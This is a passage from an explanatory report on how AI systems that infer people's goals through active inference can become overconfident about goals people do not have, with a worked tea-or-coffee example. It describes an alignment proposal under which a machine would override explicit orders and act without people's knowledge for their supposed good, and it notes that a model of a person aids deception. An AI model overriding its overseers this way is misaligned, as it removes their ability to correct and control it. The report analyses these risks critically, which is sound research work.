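# Overconfident goal misattribution by AI systems that model people as free-energy minimizers

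## What does it mean to model a person as a free-energy minimizer?

Overconfident goal misattribution is an error in which an AI system assigns a person a goal they do not have and treats it as nearly certain. Any system that infers people's goals from their behaviour can make this error. This report concerns systems based on active inference, a theory of perception and action that developed in neuroscience from the mid-2000s, largely around Karl Friston's group at University College London. These systems model a person as an agent that minimizes a quantity called free energy. They infer what such an agent would have to want in order to behave as the person does, and then help to bring it about.

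In active inference, an agent has a model of its world that predicts what it will sense, and it uses both perception and action to reduce any mismatch between prediction and sensation. It can revise its picture of the world, or it can change the world until the prediction comes true. Someone who feels cold indoors may conclude that the heating has gone off, and may also get up and turn it back on. *Resilience and active inference* distinguishes a broad and a narrow use of the term "active inference". Broadly, it means an account of how intelligent systems in general reduce this mismatch. In applied modelling, it usually means one family of models, partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the world moves in steps between discrete states that the agent cannot see directly.

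### Beliefs and variational free energy

The agent has a generative model, which is a probabilistic account of how hidden states produce observations and how actions change those states. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a creature near a heat source. The warmth the creature feels is the observation, and the temperature of the source is the hidden state. The creature can run the model forwards to predict warmth from a temperature, or backwards to form a belief about the temperature from the warmth it feels.

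The backward direction is Bayes' rule. The exact calculation sums over every combination of hidden states that could have produced the observation, which is hopeless for a model of any size. So the agent keeps an approximate belief and improves it by lowering its variational free energy, $F$:

$$F = D_{KL}[\,Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)\,] \;-\; E_{Q(s)}[\,\log P(o \mid s)\,]$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state and $o$ is the observation. $P(s)$ is the agent's earlier belief about the state, $Q(s)$ is the belief it is now adjusting, and $P(o \mid s)$ is the probability of the observation if the state is $s$. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another; it is zero when they match and never negative. $E_{Q(s)}$ is an average over states, weighted by $Q$. The first term, complexity, grows as the agent moves away from its earlier belief, and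 the second, accuracy, grows as the new belief better accounts for the observation.

A small example shows how the terms trade off. Suppose a heater is as likely to be on as off. The agent feels warmth nine times in ten when the heater is on and twice in ten when it is off, and it now feels warmth. If it ignores the warmth and stays at even odds, its free energy is 0.86 (using natural logarithms). If it becomes completely certain that the heater is on, its free energy is 0.80. The minimum, 0.60, is at a belief of 82%, which is the answer Bayes' rule gives. So minimizing free energy does not by itself push an agent towards too much certainty, because with a sound model, complete certainty has higher free energy than the Bayesian belief.

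The same quantity has a second form, which Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, sets beside the first:

$$F = D_{KL}[\,Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)\,] \;-\; \log P(o)$$

$P(s \mid o)$ is the exact posterior, the probability of each state given the observation. The term $-\log P(o)$ is the observation's surprise, which measures only how improbable the observation was under the model. The divergence cannot be negative, so free energy is never less than surprise, which is 0.60 in the heater case. Both the posterior and the surprise depend on the model. If the true state is missing from the model's state space, the set of states and goals it can represent, the agent can still reduce free energy to this minimum, but the belief its model supports will be wrong.

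### Preferences and expected free energy

For choosing what to do, the agent needs a score for the future. A policy, $\pi$, is a sequence of actions, and the score of a policy is its expected free energy, $G$. Lower is better:

$$G(\pi) = D_{KL}[\,Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,P(o)\,] \;+\; E_{Q(s \mid \pi)}[\,H[P(o \mid s)]\,]$$

$Q(o \mid \pi)$ is the probability distribution over outcomes that the agent predicts if it follows the policy, and $P(o)$ is the distribution over outcomes that it prefers. The divergence between them is the risk. $Q(s \mid \pi)$ is the distribution over hidden states that the agent predicts under the policy, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The second term, the ambiguity, is how uncertain observations would remain in the states that the policy leads to. Turning on a light in a dark room lowers the ambiguity, and so does opening a cupboard to see whether any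 tea is left. An agent of this kind therefore sometimes acts only to find something out.

*Normative active inference* (2025), a proposal for modelling legal behaviour, uses the version with preferences over outcomes. Da Costa and colleagues start from preferences over hidden states, then move to preferences over outcomes by treating a leftover term as close to zero. The shared name "free energy" is slightly misleading. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) matches the terms of variational and expected free energy, complexity with risk and accuracy with ambiguity, but warns that the two are different kinds of object, since only variational free energy is a bound on surprise.

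Active inference has no separate term for rewards or goals. Preferences are instead built into $P(o)$, as the outcomes that the agent's model treats as probable for itself, and the agent acts to make them come true. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, give the example of body temperature. A human being is "surprised", in the theory's sense, to be at 35°C and acts to avoid it. The agent also plans backwards, by assuming that its goals have already come true and inferring which actions most probably led to them.

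This formulation uses "expectation" for both what a person predicts and what they want, which ordinary speech keeps apart. A commuter may fully expect a late train without wanting one. The formula can represent the difference by putting the late train in the predictions $Q(o \mid \pi)$ and the punctual one in the preferences $P(o)$. However, an observer who sees only the commuter has to decide which expectations are predictions and which are preferences.

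The agent then follows each policy with probability proportional to $e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}$, a rule called softmax. The action precision $\gamma$ sets how consistently the agent picks the policy with the lowest expected free energy. If the agent has two policies whose expected free energies differ by 1, it chooses the better one 73% of the time with $\gamma = 1$, 98% with $\gamma = 4$, and 50% with $\gamma = 0$.

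"Precision" also has an older meaning, the inverse variance of a belief, and the two are easy to confuse. An agent treats a highly precise belief as nearly certain. *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* (Limanowski, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes precision in general as the answer to "How much do I trust this information", and reports a simulated pointing task in which setting different precisions too low or too high caused different failures. With too little precision in the choice of policy, the arm hovered between the targets without settling on one. With too much precision on the incoming sensations, it reached the targets fairly normally but had wildly exaggerated reflexes. For models with discrete states, *Precision and False Perceptual Inference* describes a link between state and observation that is pure chance at zero precision and deterministic at infinite precision.

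An agent has to estimate these quantities, as Limanowski and colleagues stress, and it can get them wrong. When a machine models a person, the precision of its own beliefs is separate from the precision it attributes to the person's actions. For example, it can hold a very precise belief that a person has low action precision, meaning it is nearly certain that the person's choices are erratic.

### What the description claims about people

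Someone who writes that people minimize free energy may be making a claim about the brain, offering a way of describing behaviour, or proposing a tool. Evidence for one does not support the others.

The claim about the brain is that neurons compute something like the quantities above. Da Costa and colleagues call this hypothesis a process theory and distinguish it from active inference as a general principle. As evidence, they cite simulations that resemble recorded brain responses, and a resemblance between the precision of policy choice and the firing of dopamine neurons. Limanowski and colleagues add a drug study that altered three of the brain's chemical signalling systems. Its results broadly matched the roles that the theory gives those systems, though they note that such joint studies are still rare. Wen speaks of "strong empirical support".

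Others dispute that. *Prediction in action*, a review that tries to put the theory on firmer empirical footing, acknowledges that critics often fault it for making few distinctive predictions that could turn out false. Bowman, Collins and colleagues (2023) raise the same doubt about a closely related theory in the title of *Is Predictive Coding Falsifiable?* The worry seems fair, because a flexible theory can reproduce a known brain signal after the fact, and such a match rules out very little.

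The descriptive claim is weaker and much harder to refute. According to *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), self-organizing systems will appear to minimize expected free energy. *Active inference and learning* starts from the premise that "everything minimises variational free energy". We can learn almost nothing about any one person from a premise that broad. Da Costa and colleagues observe that one can recast any scheme that optimizes something as surprise minimization, by declaring the optimal values to be the agent's preferences. It is therefore easy to say that some free-energy description fits a given person, but the general principle doesn't help with the harder task of finding the right one.

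An engineer can set both claims aside and use the description as a model, much as a traffic planner may treat cars as a fluid. Murray-Smith and colleagues describe several ways of doing this in computer interfaces. In the most ambitious, the computer contains an active-inference model of its user and plans its displays by predicting how the user will respond. They present this as a theory paper, with no implementation or results. The test for such a model is whether it predicts this user, in this setting, well enough for the job.

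### The alignment proposal

Most alignment designs that draw on active inference could rely on the engineer's claim alone, but the fullest statement of the idea relies on a stronger claim. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that an agent's generative model, which the paper calls a "world model", contains its preferences. A machine that learned a person's world model would therefore learn what the person wants without anyone having to write a reward function. The machine watches what the person observes and does, assumes that the person's actions minimize expected free energy, and solves the inverse problem to recover the model behind them. It then acts to fulfil the preferences in that model.

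They also offer a measure of success. A person's well-being at a given time is

$$\text{well-being} = \log P(d)$$

where $d$ is the data that the person has at that time and $P$ is the person's own generative model. Harm is the same number with the sign reversed. Life goes well, on this definition, to the extent that it goes as the person's model says it should. As support they cite the definition's standing within the active inference literature and its success in reproducing known behaviour in biological collectives under harm. That is thin ground for a theory of human welfare. A model can predict someone's choices well while the probability that it gives to their day has little to do with how good the day was.

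Da Costa and colleagues sketch Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics in this mathematics to show how the parts fit. The machine's preferences concern only harm to a target person. Its risk term compares the harm it predicts with a preferred distribution in which low harm is far more probable than high harm, and its ambiguity term favours actions that reveal how the person is faring. The machine would obey people without being programmed to, because it would learn that disobeying them harms them. It would disobey where it judged that obeying would harm them more. The researchers acknowledge that the machine would therefore do what it judged would make people better off, even without their knowledge and against their explicit orders. They suggest that designers should perhaps limit such a machine's power to intervene until it understands people well enough.

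They claim to offer only a roadmap. The ability to represent other agents whose generative models differ from one's own "remains to be developed", and anything beyond toy examples is a long way off. They also acknowledge that a good model of someone is equally useful for deceiving that person.

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, have since built a small working system in which that last point shows up clearly. Two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma over and over. In each round either player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Each agent predicts its partner's next move and scores its own options by

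$$G_{\text{social}} = (1 - \lambda)\,G_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,G_{\text{other}}$$

where $G_{\text{self}}$ and $G_{\text{other}}$ are the expected free energies for itself and for its partner, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 (only its own outcome counts) to 1 (only the partner's does). At $\lambda = 0$, learning to predict the partner produced no material gain in cooperation. Cooperation lasted only when both agents gave enough weight to each other's outcomes, and when just one of them did, the other exploited it.

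Predicting people and caring about how things turn out for them are separate parts of a design. The experiment does not show whether a machine can learn what its partner wants, because the agents infer how cooperative, consistent and caring the partner is but take the payoffs from a fixed table that both players share. In the part of the program that evaluates outcomes, expected free energy is expected payoff with the sign flipped.

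The weight $\lambda$ shows why errors about a person matter. At $\lambda = 0$, a mistaken model of the partner leads to a bad forecast and a poor move. At $\lambda = 1$, the machine evaluates every action by how much its model predicts the partner will benefit, so if the model is wrong about what the partner wants, the machine's objective is wrong too. A navigation app that misjudges a driver's destination shows the wrong map, which the driver can ignore, but a car built on the alignment proposal would drive to the wrong place if it made the same mistake.

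The mistake would also be hard for the machine to detect, because it estimates the person's well-being with the same model it used to infer their preferences. If the model has the preferences wrong, the machine counts fulfilling them as a success and treats the person's complaint as another order that it may have reason to override. Da Costa and colleagues agree that the estimate depends on the model of the person. They propose to keep improving that model using its evidence, the probability that it gives to the data. This selects the best of the models that the machine considers, but it helps only if at least one of them is good.

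They also expect such agents to be cautious, because uncertainty makes exploration worthwhile. An assistant might begin by asking what the user means, for example. But they also say that an agent switches from exploring to pursuing its goal once it has enough information, which it judges by its own uncertainty. An agent that became certain too early would therefore stop asking questions before it had enough information.

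### Two faults, and the case of Ana

An AI system makes an overconfident goal misattribution when the goal it rates most probable is not one the person has, and it gives that goal a higher probability than the evidence supports. Overconfidence is measured by calibration. Of all the goals to which a system gives a 90% probability, about nine in ten should turn out to be correct.

In a simple example, Ana drinks either tea or coffee every evening, and a household assistant observes her choices to infer which she prefers. The assistant considers two possible goals. If Ana "prefers tea", she chooses tea with probability 0.8; if she "prefers coffee", she chooses tea with probability 0.2. In active inference, "prefers tea" means that Ana's own model assigns a higher probability to evenings with tea, so choosing tea has the lower expected free energy. She then chooses tea with probability 0.8 rather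 than 1 because her action precision is limited, so she sometimes picks the other drink.

Ana has neither goal. She has coffee when she works late, which happens on 40% of evenings, and tea otherwise. Anyone who knew her working hours could predict the drink. But the assistant's model has no variable for working hours, so it can only represent this regular habit as random variation around a fixed preference.

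Each fault can occur alone. If a simpler Ana just preferred tea, an assistant that put coffee at 55% and tea at 45% would rank the wrong goal first, but it would not be overconfident, and it would have good reason to ask her or to put out both drinks. An assistant that was 99.9% sure of tea after seeing her choose it on a single evening would be right about her but still overconfident, because someone who prefers coffee also chooses tea one evening in five. If it drew the same conclusion from one evening in each of a thousand households, it would be wrong in many of them.

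Both goals are false of the real Ana, but the assistant's probabilities for them must add up to one. Even if it splits them evenly, it is certain that she has one of two fixed tastes. If it settles on tea at 99% and acts on that, she will find tea waiting on the evenings when she works late and wants coffee.

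## How does an AI work backwards from behaviour to a goal?

An assistant gets a figure such as 99% for tea by running its model of Ana forwards, once for each goal she might have, and comparing the predictions with what she did. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) proposed that people make sense of one another in this way, assuming that others act more or less rationally in pursuit of their goals and reasoning back from the action to the goal. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) developed the idea under the name Bayesian inverse planning.

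### From a list of goals to a posterior

The procedure starts with a list of candidate goals and a prior probability for each, $P(g)$. For every goal on the list, the assistant computes the expected free energy of each action open to the person, $G(a \mid g)$. The softmax rule then gives the probability of each action under that goal:

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\gamma G(a \mid g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\gamma G(a' \mid g)}}$$

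When the person acts, the assistant multiplies the prior of each goal by the probability that this goal gave to the action. It then divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. The posterior after one action becomes the prior for the next, which gives, for a series of $T$ actions,

$$P(g \mid a_1, \dots, a_T) \;\propto\; P(g) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid g)$$

The score $G$ is the only part of this procedure specific to active inference. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) follows the same steps but uses the estimated cost of a plan instead of $G$. Much of what researchers have learned about the procedure in other fields, including how it goes wrong, therefore also applies to active inference.

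Suppose "prefers tea" means that Ana's own model gives tea a probability of 0.8 and coffee 0.2. She can tell what is in her cup, so there is no ambiguity, and the expected free energy of each drink equals its surprise, which is 0.22 for tea and 1.61 for coffee. With an action precision of 1, the softmax turns these scores back into a 0.8 probability of choosing tea and 0.2 of choosing coffee. "Prefers coffee" swaps the two probabilities.

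Now take her first three evenings as if one of the two goals were correct. The assistant starts with 0.5 for each.

- On the first evening she has tea. The products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for "prefers tea" and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for "prefers coffee", so "prefers tea" rises to 0.80.
- On the second she has tea again. The products are 0.64 and 0.04, and "prefers tea" rises to 0.94.
- On the third she has coffee, and "prefers tea" falls back to 0.80.

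The coffee exactly cancels one of the teas. In this model the assistant's belief depends only on how many more teas than coffees it has seen:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{prefers tea})}{P(\text{prefers coffee})} = \gamma \,\Delta G \,(n_{\text{tea}} - n_{\text{coffee}})$$

where $\Delta G$ is the difference between the two scores, here 1.39. The order of the cups makes no difference, and neither does the kind of evening on which each one fell.

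Some actions give no information about a person's goal. If Ana boils the kettle, which she needs for either tea or coffee, both goals predict the action equally well, so the AI's belief doesn't change. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses the term "critical decision points" for situations in which the candidate goals predict clearly different actions, so watching the person helps to tell the goals apart. The paper's system also allows several ways of pursuing each goal and combines their predictions. An assistant that modelled only one way to make tea might treat an unusual teapot as evidence for coffee.

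Shortcuts in the program can also affect the AI's conclusion. The system in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) drops any hypothesis whose posterior falls below 0.1, which saves computation. With only two goals on the list, that rule would remove "prefers coffee" after Ana's second cup of tea, when its probability was 0.06. Her coffee on the third evening could not restore it, because a hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero whatever she does next.

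### Fitting the model to choices

Psychiatric researchers use this inversion to measure how people's beliefs and preferences differ. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (Schwartenbeck and Friston, 2016) works through it using active inference. The paper calls the problem "meta-Bayesian" because the observer has to form beliefs about how someone else forms beliefs.

Schwartenbeck and Friston's example is a simulated subject in a T-shaped maze. One of two arms probably holds a reward, and the subject cannot leave an arm after entering it. A cue at the bottom of the maze shows which arm to choose, so the best plan is to look at the cue first. The subject's preferences made a reward about 55 times as probable, in its own model, as a neutral outcome. Schwartenbeck and Friston simulated 128 trials, then treated the preferences and the precision as unknown and estimated both from the subject's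 choices. The estimates were reasonably close to the values they had set, though the priors pulled them towards zero. The procedure also recovered a difference in precision between two simulated groups of eight subjects.

This is a useful check that the mathematics and the software work. It is little evidence about people, because the choices were made by the same kind of model that was used to explain them. Schwartenbeck and Friston warn that such inverse problems usually have many solutions, and they consider defining the hidden states the hardest part of the exercise.

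Others have fitted models of this kind to human choices. *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* estimated each participant's precision and preferences among snacks, which is close to Ana's case. *Revealing human sensitivity to a latent temporal structure of changes* used a task of 1,000 trials but left the first 400 responses out of the calculation, because participants were probably still getting used to the task and might have been using strategies that the model did not contain. This was sensible in a laboratory, but a household assistant would have no obvious way of knowing which of Ana's evenings to leave out.

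### The effect of assumed action precision

The assistant's certainty also depends on how consistently it assumes Ana acts on her preferences. Suppose it doubles the action precision to 2 and changes nothing else. It now expects someone who prefers tea to choose it with probability 0.94 instead of 0.8, so seeing Ana choose tea once raises the probability of "prefers tea" from 0.5 to 0.94. The table gives this probability after each of the three evenings under different assumptions.

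| Assumed action precision | After tea | After tea, tea | After tea, tea, coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.996 | 0.94 |

Ana's behaviour is the same in every row. To see how misplaced the extra certainty is, imagine an assistant serving one person in each of a thousand households. Half the people prefer tea, half prefer coffee, and everyone chooses their favourite 80% of the time. If the assistant assumes a precision of 2, it will be 94% sure of each person's favourite after one cup. It would be wrong in about 59 households if that confidence were justified, but it will be wrong in about 200.

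Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They study robots that learn a reward function from human choices, and their "rationality coefficient" plays the same role as action precision. As the assumed coefficient rises, the robot's belief concentrates on fewer reward functions. If the person makes a poor choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially with the coefficient.

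An exaggerated belief in people's consistency is enough to produce overconfident goal misattribution. Suppose Ana prefers tea but happens to have coffee on the first evening. The assistant gives "prefers tea" a probability of 0.2 at a precision of 1, 0.06 at 2, and 0.004 at 4. At a precision of 4, the assistant is more than 99% sure of a goal she does not have, although the correct goal was on its list from the start.

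Assuming too little consistency does less damage than assuming too much. If a person always chooses well, the true reward is still a best explanation of their choices under any coefficient, although the robot needs more evidence to become confident when the coefficient is low. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who cannot measure the coefficient to set it low. This advice applies mainly to interpreting behaviour, because an estimate that is too low can also do harm when the robot chooses what kind of feedback to request. In one of their simulations, people were very good at comparing two options and very bad at giving demonstrations, and a robot that used the same default coefficient for both was worse at picking the more informative request.

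They also tested whether measuring the coefficient helps. In simulated grid worlds, they fitted it on four known reward functions, with five pieces of feedback for each, and then used it to infer an unknown one. When the simulated person was erratic, the fitted value clearly beat a default of 1 and did almost as well as the true value. Fitting still helped when the person was systematically short-sighted, but made no difference when the person was systematically optimistic about outcomes. A study with seven people gave similar results. Fitting helped when participants had to steer with slippery controls, and did no harm when they only had to compare two routes. Seven people are too few to estimate how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

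Ghosal and colleagues had to know what people were trying to do in order to measure how consistently they did it. Cursor movements can meet that condition. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), on systems that a person and a machine steer together, set its coefficient using 1,968 cursor trajectories with known targets. Nobody has such a record for most of what people do at home. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods for learning from human preferences still use one fixed coefficient, and proposes varying it with the expected reliability of each piece of feedback.

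Watching Ana for longer would not remove the need for outside information. In the formula for her drinks, the precision $\gamma$ appears only multiplied by $\Delta G$, the strength of her preference. If she chooses tea 94% of the time, she may have a strong preference and ordinary consistency, or a mild preference and great consistency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that one cannot identify a coefficient like $\gamma$ without a known reward to calibrate it against. Albarracin and colleagues found the same equivalence in their Prisoner's Dilemma program, where multiplying both of an agent's weights on outcomes by a constant produced exactly the same sequence of moves as multiplying its precision by that constant.

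The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of the next cup, because both readings give the same answer. It matters when the assistant has to decide how much effort to put into getting the right drink, because a person with a strong preference will mind the wrong one far more than a person with a mild preference.

Richer tasks can sometimes separate preferences from precision. In the maze, the subject also has to decide whether information is worth a detour, and the value of information does not rise in proportion to the value of the reward. That is probably why Schwartenbeck and Friston could estimate preferences and precision together. Changes in other parameters can still offset each other. *Cognitive effort and active inference* found that different combinations of its parameters led to the same behaviour. Priors then force a single answer, which is not always correct.

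### Predicting another agent on a grid

Designers have begun to put these calculations inside agents that act on the results. For instance, *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (2026) proposes placing an active-inference system between a user and a robotic arm. The system would hold beliefs about the user's preferences and move the arm accordingly.

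Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, simulated a simpler case, in which one agent models another on a grid of nine cells. Theory of mind is the ability to understand that others may have different knowledge and goals from one's own. The agent keeps its beliefs about the world separate from its beliefs about what the other agent believes, so it can represent the other as mistaken. When it plans, it predicts the other's next action by applying a softmax to the other's expected free energy. It considers its own response to each action the other might take, predicts what both agents would then observe, and repeats this up to three steps ahead before choosing what to do.

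In one simulation, two agents in opposite corners had to swap places, and the shortest route for both ran through the middle. Two agents without theory of mind collided there and stayed stuck. When one agent could model the other, it predicted the other's path and went around. In another simulation, both agents knew about the same apple, which only one of them could eat, and more apples might appear elsewhere. Both went for the known apple when they lacked theory of mind, but with it, one agent left that apple to the other and found another.

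Pitliya and colleagues gave the modelling agent the other agent's goals and a fixed model of its behaviour, so it had to infer only the other agent's beliefs. They tested this inference only lightly, since both agents could see each other's position perfectly and, in the apple task, began with the same knowledge. They leave statistical comparisons over many runs to future work.

A wrong goal would have gone unnoticed in this design, because nothing the other agent did could have changed the goal it was assigned. If the other agent had not wanted an apple, the modelling agent would still have left the known apple for it and looked elsewhere.

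### Learning about a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Albarracin and colleagues go further, because their agents learn what kind of partner they have. They use a particle filter, a method that keeps a set of guesses (the particles) and gives each a weight. Every particle describes a partner by four numbers: a general bias towards cooperation ($\alpha$), a tendency to return the other player's last known move ($\rho$), an action precision ($\gamma$) and a weight on the other player's outcomes ($\lambda_j$). It predicts cooperation with probability

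$$P(\text{cooperate}) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,[\alpha + \rho f + 5\lambda_j - p - 1]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which is a softmax for two options. The term $f$ is +1 if the agent's last known move was to cooperate and −1 if it was to defect, and $p$ is the partner's estimate of how likely the agent is to cooperate. After each round, the filter multiplies each particle's weight by the probability that the particle assigned to the partner's actual move, just as the household assistant does with its two goals.

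Suppose two particles have no bias, no reciprocity, a precision of 1 and a $p$ of one half. The one with $\lambda_j = 0.7$ predicts cooperation with probability 0.88, and the one with $\lambda_j = 0.1$ predicts it with probability 0.27. If both start out equally likely, observing one act of cooperation raises the probability of the more caring description ($\lambda_j = 0.7$) to 77%.

The filter settled on a strongly positive cooperation bias when the partner put a weight of 0.7 on others' outcomes, and on a negative one when the weight was 0.1. In both cases its uncertainty shrank as the game went on. The filter can therefore distinguish cooperative partners from uncooperative ones, but the shrinking uncertainty measures only the filter's confidence in its estimate.

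The bias $\alpha$ and the weight $\lambda_j$ enter the formula only through the sum $\alpha + 5\lambda_j$, so a partner with a bias of 3 and a weight of 0.1 behaves exactly like a partner with no bias and a weight of 0.7. However many rounds they play, an AI can infer only the sum from their moves. Any conclusion about whether a partner cares or just cooperates out of habit has to come from the priors. The two partners might still behave quite differently in another game.

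Learning about the partner changed the agents' behaviour slightly. With the partner's weight at 0.7, the largest gain came when the learning agent's own weight was 0.4, where learning raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8% of rounds. Cooperation rose from 11.7% to 13.7% at a weight of 0.3, and from 1.8% to 2.2% at 0.2. At 0.5 and above, the agents cooperated almost all the time with or without learning.

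The agent's model of its partner mattered more when the agent planned further ahead. One partner played tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's previous move. Against this partner, the agent cooperated in 95% of rounds when it looked two moves ahead, but in only 47% when it looked one move ahead. It had learned that cooperating now would lead its partner to cooperate later. Looking further ahead made little difference with the other fixed partners, whose moves hardly depended on the agent's. If the agent's model of its partner were wrong, planning further ahead would presumably magnify the effect of the mistake too.

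Both systems were tested only with other programs as partners, in games with four joint outcomes in one case and nine cells in the other. Apart from a few fixed strategies, those programs chose their actions by much the same rule that the modelling agent assumed, which is the assumption most in doubt for Ana. An agent that assumes its partner is structured like itself also has an advantage in these tests that an assistant would not have with her. The results show that an acting agent can run the inversion, but they don't show how often it would find a person's real goal or how well its confidence would match its accuracy.

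Even accurate predictions would not determine how such an agent acts. Albarracin and colleagues also paired an agent that put a weight of 0.6 on its partner's outcomes with a partner that always defected. The agent's forecasts were almost perfect, with a Brier score of 0.001. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened. Zero is perfect, and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. Yet the agent kept cooperating for 100 rounds, earning nothing while its partner earned 5 points a round.

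The agent's objective explains this. When the partner defects, cooperating gives the agent 0 and the partner 5, which the agent values at 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3. Defecting gives each of them 1, which the agent values at 1. The agent knew its partner would defect and cooperated because it judged being exploited to be the better result.

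## Can behaviour alone separate what a person wants from what the person believes?

The calculations so far assumed that Ana knows what is in her kitchen. If she knows there is coffee and makes tea, her choice is evidence about her taste. But she would also make tea if she loved coffee and believed it had run out. If Ana dislikes coffee, the assistant can stop buying it, but if she thinks there is none left, the assistant should tell her about the full jar.

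Suppose her own model covers three outcomes: having tea, having coffee, and reaching for the coffee jar and finding it empty. We can compare two versions of her, ignoring her working hours.

- One Ana prefers tea and knows the jar is full. Her model gives tea a probability of 0.76, coffee 0.19 and the empty jar 0.05. The expected free energy is 0.27 for tea and 1.66 for coffee.
- The other prefers coffee and is sure the jar is empty. Her model gives coffee 0.75, tea 0.20 and the empty jar 0.05. The expected free energy is 1.61 for tea and 3.00 for reaching for the jar.

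The difference is 1.39 in both cases, so with an action precision of 1, Ana chooses tea with probability 0.8 under either explanation. Each evening of tea multiplies the probability of both explanations by 0.8, which leaves their ratio unchanged. If Ana has tea for a hundred evenings without opening the jar, an assistant that started at even odds between the two explanations will still be at even odds. An assistant that assumed she knew about the coffee would, after seven evenings, be 99.99% sure she preferred tea.

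Researchers who fit such models to people know well the distinction between beliefs and preferences. *Observing the Observer (I)* (Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, 2010) separates a perceptual model, which describes what a subject believes, from a response model, which predicts what the subject does given those beliefs and the subject's preferences. But even when a model represents beliefs and preferences separately, the data may not be enough to distinguish them.

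### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem shows how general the problem is. Erich Lehmann in 1947 and Abraham Wald in 1950 gave simple forms of it, and Le Cam and Brown later generalized it, according to *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021). A decision rule specifies what to do after each possible observation. It is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. When the number of states is finite, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior, meaning that it minimizes expected loss for someone with those beliefs.

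Suppose a coffee-lover assigns a loss of 0 to coffee, 0.5 to tea and 1 to finding the coffee jar empty. Always having tea gives her a loss of 0.5 whether the jar is full or empty, while always reaching for the jar gives her a loss of 0 if it is full and 1 if it is empty. Neither rule is better in both states, so always having tea is admissible. It is the better rule if she thinks the jar is probably empty.

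If she looks in the jar first, always having tea is no longer admissible, because she could switch to coffee whenever the jar is full and be no worse off when it is empty. Always having tea is then not optimal under any belief that leaves some chance of a full jar. Admissibility therefore rules out some combinations of goal and behaviour, but in this example only if she looks before choosing.

*What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) and *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* both use the theorem to explain why active inference can replace cost functions with prior beliefs. Friston, Adams and Montague add that the pair of prior and cost is not necessarily unique, since different combinations can produce the same decisions. Treating costs as priors makes the mathematics more uniform, but it doesn't help an observer work out what Ana wants. Her liking for coffee and her belief about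 the jar are now parts of one generative model, and her behaviour shows only their combined effect.

Friston and colleagues point out that prior beliefs can specify movements that no value function over states could, such as the rotational parts of walking and writing. Both versions of Ana fit the description of a free-energy minimizer, whichever drink she wants.

Psychiatrists have used the theorem to make sense of unusual behaviour. According to *Computational psychiatry*, it means that a patient can be fully characterized by her prior beliefs if she is treated as an ideal Bayesian observer. The paper acknowledges that some might read this as a licence for "just so" stories. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* applies the theorem to "any behavior", omitting the admissibility condition, and recommends asking what a person would have to believe for the behaviour to be optimal.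 That may be a good question for a therapist to ask, but if the theorem guarantees an answer, finding one is no evidence that the patient holds the belief.

*Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* calls this an "embarrassment of Bayesian riches". It suggests that in drug-induced psychosis and dementia the person's inference itself has probably broken down, yet some choice of priors and utilities would make even the resulting behaviour look optimal. This is trivially true if utilities can be chosen freely, because any behaviour is optimal for someone indifferent to every outcome.

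### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

The complete class theorem applies to people who decide well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn about people who may decide badly. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. They assume the observer already knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

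Armstrong and Mindermann start from the fact that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because for each reward function there is a planner that ignores it and still produces the observed behaviour. They call the proof trivial. Using an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, they then show that whatever a machine does, it cannot rule out a reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Regret is the shortfall from the best result the machine could have achieved.

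The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. They construct three absurd descriptions that fit the behaviour perfectly. The table applies these to Ana, assuming the observer knows her whole routine, including the coffee on late working nights.

| Description | What Ana wants | How she chooses |
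|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Coffee when she works late, tea otherwise | Fairly well, with some slips |
| Indifferent | Nothing | She follows her routine regardless |
| Greedy | To do exactly what her routine prescribes | She always picks the best action |
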